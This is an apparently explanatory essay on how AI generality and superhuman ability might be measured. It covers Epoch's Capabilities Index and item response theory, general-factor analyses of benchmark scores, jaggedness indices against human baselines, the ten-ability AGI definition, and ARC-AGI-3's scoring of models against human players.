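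*From AGI to ASI* acknowledges the objection that an average over all computable worlds may not measure what matters in ours. One remedy it mentions is to count only tasks of current or future human interest, though a strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. A less strict remedy is to choose a reference machine that gives such tasks more weight. This would make the score more relevant, but somebody would have to defend the weighting, as with any other index.

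Majumdar thinks a choice of this kind is unavoidable. By his definition, an agent has AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of measuring performance and a budget of resources. The Legg–Hutter score is one such choice of tasks and weights, with no limit on computing power. To prove that generality is relative, he shows that an agent passes if all the probability goes to a task it does well and fails if all the probability goes to a task it does badly.

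Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile. Suppose an agent must succeed on 95 per cent of tasks but cannot do one of them. If we move 6 per cent of the probability to that task, the agent no longer meets the requirement. He describes the shift needed as "arbitrarily small", but his proof requires one larger than the permitted failure rate. An agent that originally had no chance of being given a task it would fail would still meet the requirement after any shift of up to 5 per cent.

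He also proves that if we know nothing about the probabilities, the only average we can guarantee is the agent's result on its worst task. In the example with the maze and the card game, this is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so a very cautious buyer would prefer B.

Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI without a specified distribution of tasks are "not false but undefined", which sounds much like Kelly's "meaningless". But his theorems are about whether a single agent is general enough, not whether it outperforms people. A machine that at least matched people on every task in a fixed set, and beat them on some, would do at least as well as them under every distribution of those tasks, just as the container ship is larger than a person under every weighting. Whether a machine is superhuman would still depend on the set, since a pocket calculator already is if the set contains only arithmetic,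 and nothing ever will be if it contains every computable environment.

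## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one number from many tests

Legg and Hutter derived their weights from a principle, and nobody can compute the result. Psychologists who study human abilities instead give many people many different tests and use the scores to work out how much weight each test should get. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If AI models show a similar pattern, their test scores might give us the metric that Kelly thinks we lack.

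### The general factor in people

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the research on people before applying its methods to AI. Psychologists have found positive correlations between mental tests across many populations and sets of tests. They often summarize these correlations with the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, typically 40 to 60 per cent.

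A simple case shows how this figure relates to the correlations. If K tests all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The share for ten tests is 46 per cent when each pair has a correlation of 0.4, and 10 per cent, the lowest possible, when the tests are unrelated.

So about half of the variation between people lies outside g, and having more g is far from dominance. If scores follow a bell curve, two tests with a correlation of 0.4 will rank two people in opposite orders more than a third of the time. But combining many tests gives a much steadier ranking. Krakauer cites research in which independently designed sets of tests produced g scores that correlated above 0.95. So for people, we have an index whose weights come from data and that hardly changes when psychologists use different tests.

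Psychologists disagree about whether g causes the correlations or only summarizes them. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and Arthur Jensen as the speed or efficiency of the brain. On either view, a single property of a person helps with every test. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could arise without one. If the mind contains 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The first component of ten such tests accounts for 55 per cent of the variation, as it might in real people, even though this imaginary mind has no general ability.

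According to *mutualism*, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier, so the two skills become correlated even if they started out unrelated. *Process overlap theory* (Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, 2016) is closer to Thomson's idea. It holds that different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, and that some processes, such as controlling attention, matter for many tests. If any of these accounts is right, g resembles a cost-of-living index, which summarizes many prices but doesn't cause them to rise.

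This dispute makes little difference to how we rank people who have taken the same tests, but it matters more for machines. If g only summarizes how human abilities overlap and develop, a machine that acquired its abilities differently might have no general factor, or one that means something else.

### How Epoch's index works

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, uses a method from educational testing called *item response theory*, which can compare students who sat different exams. AI models have the same problem. Researchers test them on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and replace a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore give each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

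1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals the difficulty, its expected score is 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles with coloured grids, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ability of 150, the formula gives

1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 1 / (1 + 0.381) ≈ 0.72

or 72 per cent. WeirdML, where models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08. The same model should score only 59 per cent there, because its lead of 4.6 points counts for less.

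The formula is much like Elo's for chess, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the known scores. This method can also compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. On the easy one, model A scores 50 per cent and model B scores 73, which puts B about 1 point ahead. On the hard one, B scores 27 per cent and model C scores 50, which puts C about 1 point ahead of B. C is therefore about 2 points ahead of A, even though they took different benchmarks.

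The method relies heavily on links like these. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible combinations. The current Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and its fitting method also gives a range of plausible values for each model.

As with Elo ratings, only the differences between scores matter. Stretching the scale also leaves every expected score the same if the slopes shrink to match. Epoch therefore has to fix two points, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

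### The scores of the leading models

These are some of the values that Epoch AI gives in a table running to summer 2026:

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
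| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. We can be confident that the four newest models are all ahead of GPT-5, but not about their order, because their intervals overlap almost completely.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives later figures of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly higher than the one in the table. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the data together, so a model's value can change when other models get new results.

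Lee also gives separate scores by subject. GPT-6 Astra has a mathematics score of 170, which means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with an overall index of 170. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. Astra's overall lead of two points therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks, and a software company could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

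### What the formula assumes

Every slope in the index is positive, so the formula predicts that a model with higher ability will do better on every benchmark. If the formula fitted perfectly, any two models with different index values would be like the container ship and the person, and the choice of weights wouldn't change which ranked higher. The formula's fit is therefore a rough guide to how close AI models come to a simple ranking.

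Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model, and chose this version because it was the simplest. The formula works fairly well, accounting for an average of 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. Some of its errors follow a clear pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google are optimizing for different things.

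They also compared the index with the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes at a given success rate. A model's score on the index accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks. So the index captures something that most single tests miss, although part of the agreement must come from newer models being better at nearly everything.

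People still influence the weights, because Epoch chooses which benchmarks to include. It looks for diverse, widely used ones that test economically valuable skills and that models have not yet mastered. The fitting method also favours benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. Suppose a new benchmark measured something vital, such as knowing when to ask for help, but models' scores on it were unrelated to their scores elsewhere. The fit would give it a very shallow slope, and it would barely affect the index. A small weight therefore shows that a skill is only weakly related to the others, not that it is unimportant.

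### Is there a g for AI models?

Krakauer applied principal component analysis to AI models. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions). The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, far more than g does in people.

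But his models came out over several years, and later models are better at almost everything, which strengthens the correlations between tests. Similarly, in a study of children aged 4 to 18, scores in reading, arithmetic and drawing would correlate strongly, mainly because the teenagers would do better than the youngest children at all three. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77 per cent. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, with 591 models and 12 benchmarks, found a general factor with a share of about 66 per cent. They thought "achievement" described it better than "intelligence", since the benchmarks seemed to measure acquired knowledge much more than the ability to reason about new problems.

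Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains about half of the variation in the data behind the index. Krakauer's figure is 90 per cent, but it comes from fewer and less varied benchmarks. Both results show a strong general factor, because the share expected by chance falls as benchmarks are added. With five benchmarks the first component can't explain less than 20 per cent of the variation, while with thirty unrelated ones it would explain only about 3 per cent.

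Even with a strong common factor, benchmarks can rank models differently. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks. If scores followed a bell curve, two typical benchmarks would rank two models in opposite orders a little under a quarter of the time. The rate is probably higher for models of the same age, because the overall figure includes pairs such as a 2019 model and a 2025 model, which almost any test would rank in the same order.

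The second component differs between the studies. In Krakauer's data, it accounts for 7 per cent of the variation and separates school arithmetic and short programs from competition mathematics and hard science. In Epoch's data, it is only borderline significant. Models that score high on Epoch's second component are good at *agentic* tasks, in which they carry out many steps on a computer, and weaker on vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the bottom five all came from OpenAI.

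Krakauer thinks the general factor hides specialized abilities that compete with one another. After he subtracted the first component, the 10 correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and 7 were negative. This is weaker evidence of competition than it seems, because the subtraction alone can produce such an average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's scores adds up to about zero. Five remainders that always sum to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of −0.25, even if no abilities compete. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond, at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval, at 0.53.

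He also argues that the general factor is declining. On four benchmarks, its share was 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent over the next six months and 64 per cent after that. The last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that it can't confirm a second factor. The share could also have fallen because scores bunch together as models approach full marks on a benchmark, so small accidental differences make up more of the remaining variation.

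### Why the scores move together

AI benchmark scores raise a dispute similar to the one over human g. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves a model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because companies pay to develop the many abilities customers want.

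The benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, so we can't tell from correlations alone which one we are in. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. One could test which world we are in with a benchmark for an unusual skill that no company had trained for. In the deep world, models with a high index would do well on it anyway. Such a skill is hard to find, because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

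The answer matters for forecasting superhuman machines. In the deep world, progress on the skills companies measure would carry over to skills nobody measures, and machines might surpass people at many things in quick succession. In the contingent world, machines could stay below human level for a long time at anything no company thought worth working on.

### People are not on the scale

Epoch AI fits the index using only the benchmark scores of AI models, so no value of it stands for an average person or an expert. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both try to capture a broad ability, and the numbers look similar. But psychologists set an IQ of 100 at the average for people, while the index's fixed points are two AI models. GPT-6 Astra's index of 166 puts it 16 points ahead of GPT-5, but doesn't show whether either model is ahead of a human.

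Epoch could add people to the index by giving them the same benchmarks and fitting the formula again, but the result would make sense only if the benchmarks worked the same way for people and models. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*. A test has it if two test-takers with equal ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. A vocabulary-heavy reasoning test in English lacks it when the groups are native speakers and recent immigrants still learning the language, because an immigrant who reasons equally well will score lower. In Epoch's formula, invariance requires each benchmark to have the same difficulty and slope for people as for models.

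A strong general factor within each group doesn't guarantee this. Here are some invented scores:

| | Visual puzzles | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Person 1 | 70 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 90 | 40 |

Model 2 beats model 1 on both tests, and person 2 beats person 1 on both, so the scores correlate perfectly within each group. But both people beat both models on the puzzles, and both models beat both people on the science questions. Across all four, the correlation is about −0.66. One number correctly ranks the models and the people within their own groups, but no single ability explains all four sets of scores.

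Epoch's own figures show how badly this could go. We can turn the formula round to find the ability that matches a score of p:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose a person who is good at puzzles but has never learned to program scores 90 per cent on ARC-AGI and 10 per cent on WeirdML. The ARC-AGI score corresponds to an ability of about 156, above GPT-5's, and the WeirdML score to about 118, below GPT-4's. We could still fit a single ability to both scores, but it would fall between these values and predict both scores badly.

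The time horizon does use people, but only to measure how long a task is. Comparing a model with people requires people to do the same work to the same standard, and a high index can mislead readers about how the model would compare. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. The work of one research organization is a narrow sample, but the result shows that a model can outperform every other model and still fall short of a human baseline.

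### Savant systems and strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of a single scale. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is far above people in some abilities and far below them in others. Schneider thinks AI may never pass through a stage of being roughly human-like in all its abilities, though many writers expect it to do so before it becomes superintelligent. If she is right, people waiting for a machine that acts just like us could be caught off guard.

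Her examples are chatbots that can do things no person can but struggle with basic tasks such as counting. One is Llama 2, whose largest version has an index of about 114, some 50 points below the leading models of 2026. Newer models may not share that generation's particular weaknesses, but any system that combines a superhuman skill with a serious deficit still belongs to her category.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar" kind that resembles our own. Strangeness is a matter of degree, so an octopus is stranger to us than a dog, and AI is stranger than either. They expect a strange intelligence to make mistakes that few people would make, even in areas where it is brilliant. KataGo, which plays Go better than any professional but loses a ring of stones to a trick, fits this description. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we don't consider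 people unintelligent for falling for optical illusions, though someone who sees a machine make a strange mistake may conclude that it isn't really intelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they deny that anyone can turn it into one number without making arbitrary choices. One researcher might list all types of task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another could make equally sensible choices and get a very different result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither number would be the system's true level of intelligence.

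Getting a different number from a different formula is not a problem in itself, since 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. The objection is serious only if reasonable formulas rank systems differently, which depends on how strongly scores on different tests are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly acknowledge this when they write that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. For people, they rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thought that different intellectual skills were poorly correlated. The research on g is evidence against this view. Any two tests may rank people differently quite often, but large sets of tests rank them in almost the same way, whoever designs them.

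AI models' scores on different tests are also correlated strongly enough to limit how much the choice of weights affects their ranking. GPT-5 is 24 points ahead of GPT-4, and it is hard to think of a sensible set of weights that would reverse their order. But sensible weights could put either GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1 ahead of the other, because each leads in a subject that many people care about. So an overall score is a good guide to which of two models is more capable only when the gap between them is large.

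Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is much stronger when they compare machines with people. They note that language models can already beat the average person on IQ tests, but that we shouldn't conclude the models have reached human level in general. A high IQ score may go along with many other abilities in people, but we can't assume that it does in a machine. This is a failure of measurement invariance, and strong correlations between test scores across AI models don't fix it.

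They also predict, much as Kelly does, that as long as AI works differently from the human brain, people will probably keep some strengths that machines can't match. A different design is a reason to expect an unusual pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but even a machine's weakest abilities could be above ours.

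## The jaggedness index: measuring unevenness against people

Researchers who doubt that one number can compare a machine with people can publish a separate score for each ability instead. They then don't have to decide how much each ability counts, and readers can look up the ones they care about. But a long list of scores doesn't show at a glance how uneven the abilities are. Many researchers now call this unevenness *jaggedness*, and some have tried to measure it.

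### Where "jagged" comes from

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, introduced the image of a jagged border between what AI can and can't do. The border is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. In the study, 758 management consultants did realistic tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. On most tasks, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, those with GPT-4 did faster and better work. But on one business problem, which the researchers chose because they expected it to be beyond GPT-4, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

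*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that users often can't see where a model's weak spots are. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a very similar one, so users can't tell from its average accuracy when to trust it.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote about "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. He meant that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems and still fail at "very dumb" ones, such as saying which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy admitted that he might have seen the phrase there, according to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

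### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that passes everything scores 100 per cent.

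| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on three, so it would have the higher total under any positive weights. But how far it falls short of a well-educated adult depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage were left out, GPT-5 would score 63 per cent. If that ability counted for 20 per cent and the other nine shared the rest equally, it would score 51 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

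The zero for long-term memory storage is the best reason to look at the profile. The sample questions ask a model to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation, or the plot of a film it watched last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 per cent overall and zero on memory storage, and would have a kind of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They also warn that companies can hide this gap by letting a model search stored documents or reread very long texts, neither of which the researchers consider a substitute for learning.

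Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ten scores because this lets strength in one ability make up for total failure in another. He calculates a range of averages, from the arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply, and then averages the results. GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5's falls from 58 per cent, its total in the version of the scores he used, to 24 per cent.

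A difficulty with this method is that the result can depend heavily on how zeros are handled. The geometric mean, which lies in the middle of Fourati's range, multiplies the scores, so a single zero would make the result zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number is a millionth of full marks, the GPT-5 scores in the table have a geometric mean of about 15 per cent. If it is 1 per cent of full marks, the mean is about 39 per cent. We can't use the test to choose between these numbers if it can't distinguish between no memory and 1 per cent of a person's memory. Fourati also notes that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles, but this is weak support, since the puzzles' designers could have made them easier or harder.

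Nobody seems to have updated the scores. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish their results still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably do better on several abilities, but some evidence suggests that the memory gap remains. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience. Getting better at a game is a different skill from remembering a grocery list, though both require a system to keep what it has learned.

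The total also can't show that a machine is superhuman. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, and it would get no more if it outperformed every mathematician alive. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the distance to human level, and they set 100 per cent at the level of one very proficient adult, not everybody's combined knowledge. One of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, agrees with Kelly that cognition is many things and welcomes the paper's attempt to break it into parts, but he evidently doesn't think this makes "human level" meaningless. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he explains that he doesn't accept every detail of the paper but signed it because he strongly supports its goal of spelling out what it means to have a mind as flexible and general as a human one.

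### The superhuman level in "Levels of AGI"

An earlier scheme does continue above human level. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how many tasks it can do, which Krakauer describes as depth against breadth. It defines the levels of performance by percentiles of skilled adults. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, a "competent" AGI beats half of them, an "expert" one beats 90 per cent, and the top level requires beating all humans. *Levels of AGI* calls this top level "superhuman". It applies the word to narrow systems such as the chess program Stockfish, and reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that reaches the level across a wide range of tasks.

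This definition is clear about the human baseline, but it doesn't measure how far ahead a machine is. A program that narrowly beat the best human would be superhuman, although Bostrom's definition requires it to do "greatly" better. Percentiles also give no obvious level to a system that beats 99 per cent of people at half its tasks and 10 per cent at the rest. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from the same company, reports a "cognitive profile" covering ten faculties, which would at least show such a pattern.

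### How the index works

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a number for the unevenness itself. They first convert a model's score on each task to a common scale:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score, and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people's scores vary. A z of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, that is higher than about 84 per cent of people.

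Some values of z could be enormous. If no human can do a task at all, everyone scores zero, σ is zero, and z is infinite. Morris and colleagues therefore choose a limit C, for example 3, and count anything above C as C and anything below −C as −C. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the resulting numbers:

J = √( [(z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²] / N )

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the model's average z. J can't be less than 0 or more than C.

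Their worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest with 15 questions, on which the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is the set of puzzles with coloured grids that Epoch also uses in its index, and people average 64.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 22.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 13.20 in mathematics and 41 per cent on the puzzles, which gives

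(13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 and (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two values of z, here about 1.50.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, score out of 15 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics, z | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning, score | 41% | 75% |
| Visual reasoning, z | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | 1.50 | 0.91 |

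Gemini 3 Pro improved at both tasks but much more at the weaker one, so J fell by 0.60. It also scores above the human average on both. The parody's claim that a machine will be larger than humans on some metrics and smaller on others was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro on these two tests, but not of Gemini 3 Pro one generation later.

Being above average on two tests is a modest achievement, though. If scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 3 Pro's z of 0.47 on the puzzles means that about 32 per cent of people would still do better.

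### What moves the number

Two tasks are too few to measure how uneven a model is across all its abilities, and Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method. Adding a third task on which Gemini 3 Pro has a z of −2 would nearly double its J, from 0.91 to 1.76, and the model would no longer beat the average person on every task. The choice of tasks can therefore change the result a great deal, even though every task has the same weight.

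The human samples in the example also differ. The mathematics contest is open only to school students who did well in an earlier one, and Morris and colleagues treat its contestants as experts. The puzzle average comes from ordinary people. As an invented example, ordinary adults who took the mathematics contest might answer 1 question correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Both models would then exceed the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would be about 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. J would still fall between the two models, but both would look much more jagged than before.

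The limit hides the most extreme strengths. A program that is 4 standard deviations above people at one task and 400 above them at another gets a 3 for both. If these are its only tasks, its J is 0 and it counts as perfectly smooth. A lower limit can also exaggerate an improvement. Lowering C to 2 would reduce Gemini 3 Pro's J from 0.91 to 0.76 but leave Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 1.50.

A test's maximum score also limits how high z can go. Full marks give a z of 2.50 in the mathematics contest but only 1.57 on the puzzles, because the average person gets most of the puzzles right. A model with perfect scores on both would therefore have a J of 0.47. To bring J down to 0, it would have to get about three mathematics questions wrong. This limit matters in practice because GPT-5.2 Pro had already scored 90.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

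A model that is 2 standard deviations below the human average at everything has a J of 0, and so does one that is 2 above it at everything. J therefore doesn't show how good a model is compared with people. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and want people to read J alongside a model's general level. The average z partly shows that level, but it can hide a weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average was above the human average even though its visual reasoning was well below it. The lowest z, which rose from −1.02 to 0.47, is a better test of whether a model is ahead everywhere.

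A lower J isn't always safer either. Morris and colleagues suggest that a jagged system may need people to fill its gaps, which would make it less likely to escape human control. But they also worry about a system with superhuman skill in one area and too little common sense to use it safely. They expect that strengths in a few areas could transform society long before a system reaches human level at everything.

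### Unevenness by human standards

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric", because a model counts as jagged only when its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. Measured against a calculator, a person would look uneven, much worse at multiplication and much better at most other tasks. A list of human abilities may also leave out things that machines can do and people can't. The index is therefore better suited to describing how a machine differs from us than to ranking minds in general.

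No individual is perfectly smooth by this measure, because everyone is better at some things than others. For that reason, Morris and colleagues use the average of many people as the baseline. To estimate how uneven a typical person is, suppose one group of people took both tests in the example, their scores followed a bell curve, and the correlation between the tests was 0.4, which is typical for mental tests. The average person's J would be about 0.44. Roughly one person in ten would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and fewer than one in a hundred would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

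The index also uses people to set its unit, which is the standard deviation of human scores on each test. Suppose people average 98 per cent at naming everyday objects, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A machine that scores 88 per cent is 5 standard deviations behind. On a test where the standard deviation is 25 points, the same 10-point shortfall would put it only 0.4 behind. The index therefore emphasizes failures at things nearly everyone can do, which are the failures that led Karpathy to coin the term "jagged intelligence". But how much people vary on a test may have little to do with how much failing it matters.

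Without a human baseline, models can appear to become more uneven as they improve. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) gave models 155 open-ended scientific questions and counted how many ideas each could produce before it repeated itself or stopped making sense. Stronger models varied more from question to question, producing dozens of ideas for some and very few for others, whereas weak models produced few for all of them. This is compatible with the falling J of the Gemini models. If a model doubled its count on every question, the gap between its highest and lowest counts would double too, even though its relative strengths hadn't changed. People might also have far more ideas about some of these questions than others, but the study didn't test this.

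### What a score says about an ability

All these methods start from test scores. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the same score may be much weaker evidence of a machine's abilities than of a person's. One problem is that the model may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones.

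A model may also get the right answer for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a program that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which doctors had more often placed beside malignant lesions. A model's success may depend on the question's wording, too. When researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were rather small, every model they tested did substantially worse.

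Tests designed for people rely on assumptions about people. An examiner can take a good result in a law exam as a sign that the candidate will cope with real cases, because no candidate has memorized a large part of the internet. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar objection to the ten-ability test of AGI. A standard procedure makes the results repeatable, but it doesn't guarantee measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in people and in AI systems. Epoch would also need measurement invariance before it could put people on its scale.

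Mitchell's criticism affects what we can conclude from the index more than how it works. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z of 1.99 puts its *score* in about the top 3 per cent of contestants. A student with that score could almost certainly solve the same problems reworded, but we would have to check that the model can. The criticism also applies to low scores, since a model could fail the puzzles because of how the grids were presented.

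Good scores can still be evidence of ability. Memorized answers can't explain success on questions written after a model's training, and Mitchell mentions that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. Her examples of brittleness also come from particular models, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. Researchers can test for the weaknesses she describes with control experiments, as psychologists who study animals do.

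*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes such a test for the ten-ability profile. Researchers would measure the profile, change the conditions, measure it again and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A low correlation would mean that the model's strengths and weaknesses had shifted and the original profile was fragile. But the correlation would still be perfect if every score fell by half, so the paper adds a second number comparing the average score before and after.

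## GPT-6 Astra: one model's results beside human results

Garfinkel and colleagues joked that any machine would be larger than people on some metrics and smaller on others, and Kelly predicted much the same about intelligence. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026, is a good model for checking that prediction. One of its best-known results comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that compares a model's moves with those of people playing the same games.

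### How ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with people

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so players only need to understand basic ideas, such as the fact that objects persist and can block each other.

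The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco and had ten people try each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, having never seen the game before. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took. The middle person's count is the human baseline, or the slower of the middle two if the number of people is even. A model's score for the level is then

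S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the model took. Squaring the ratio punishes waste. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes before each one, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out.

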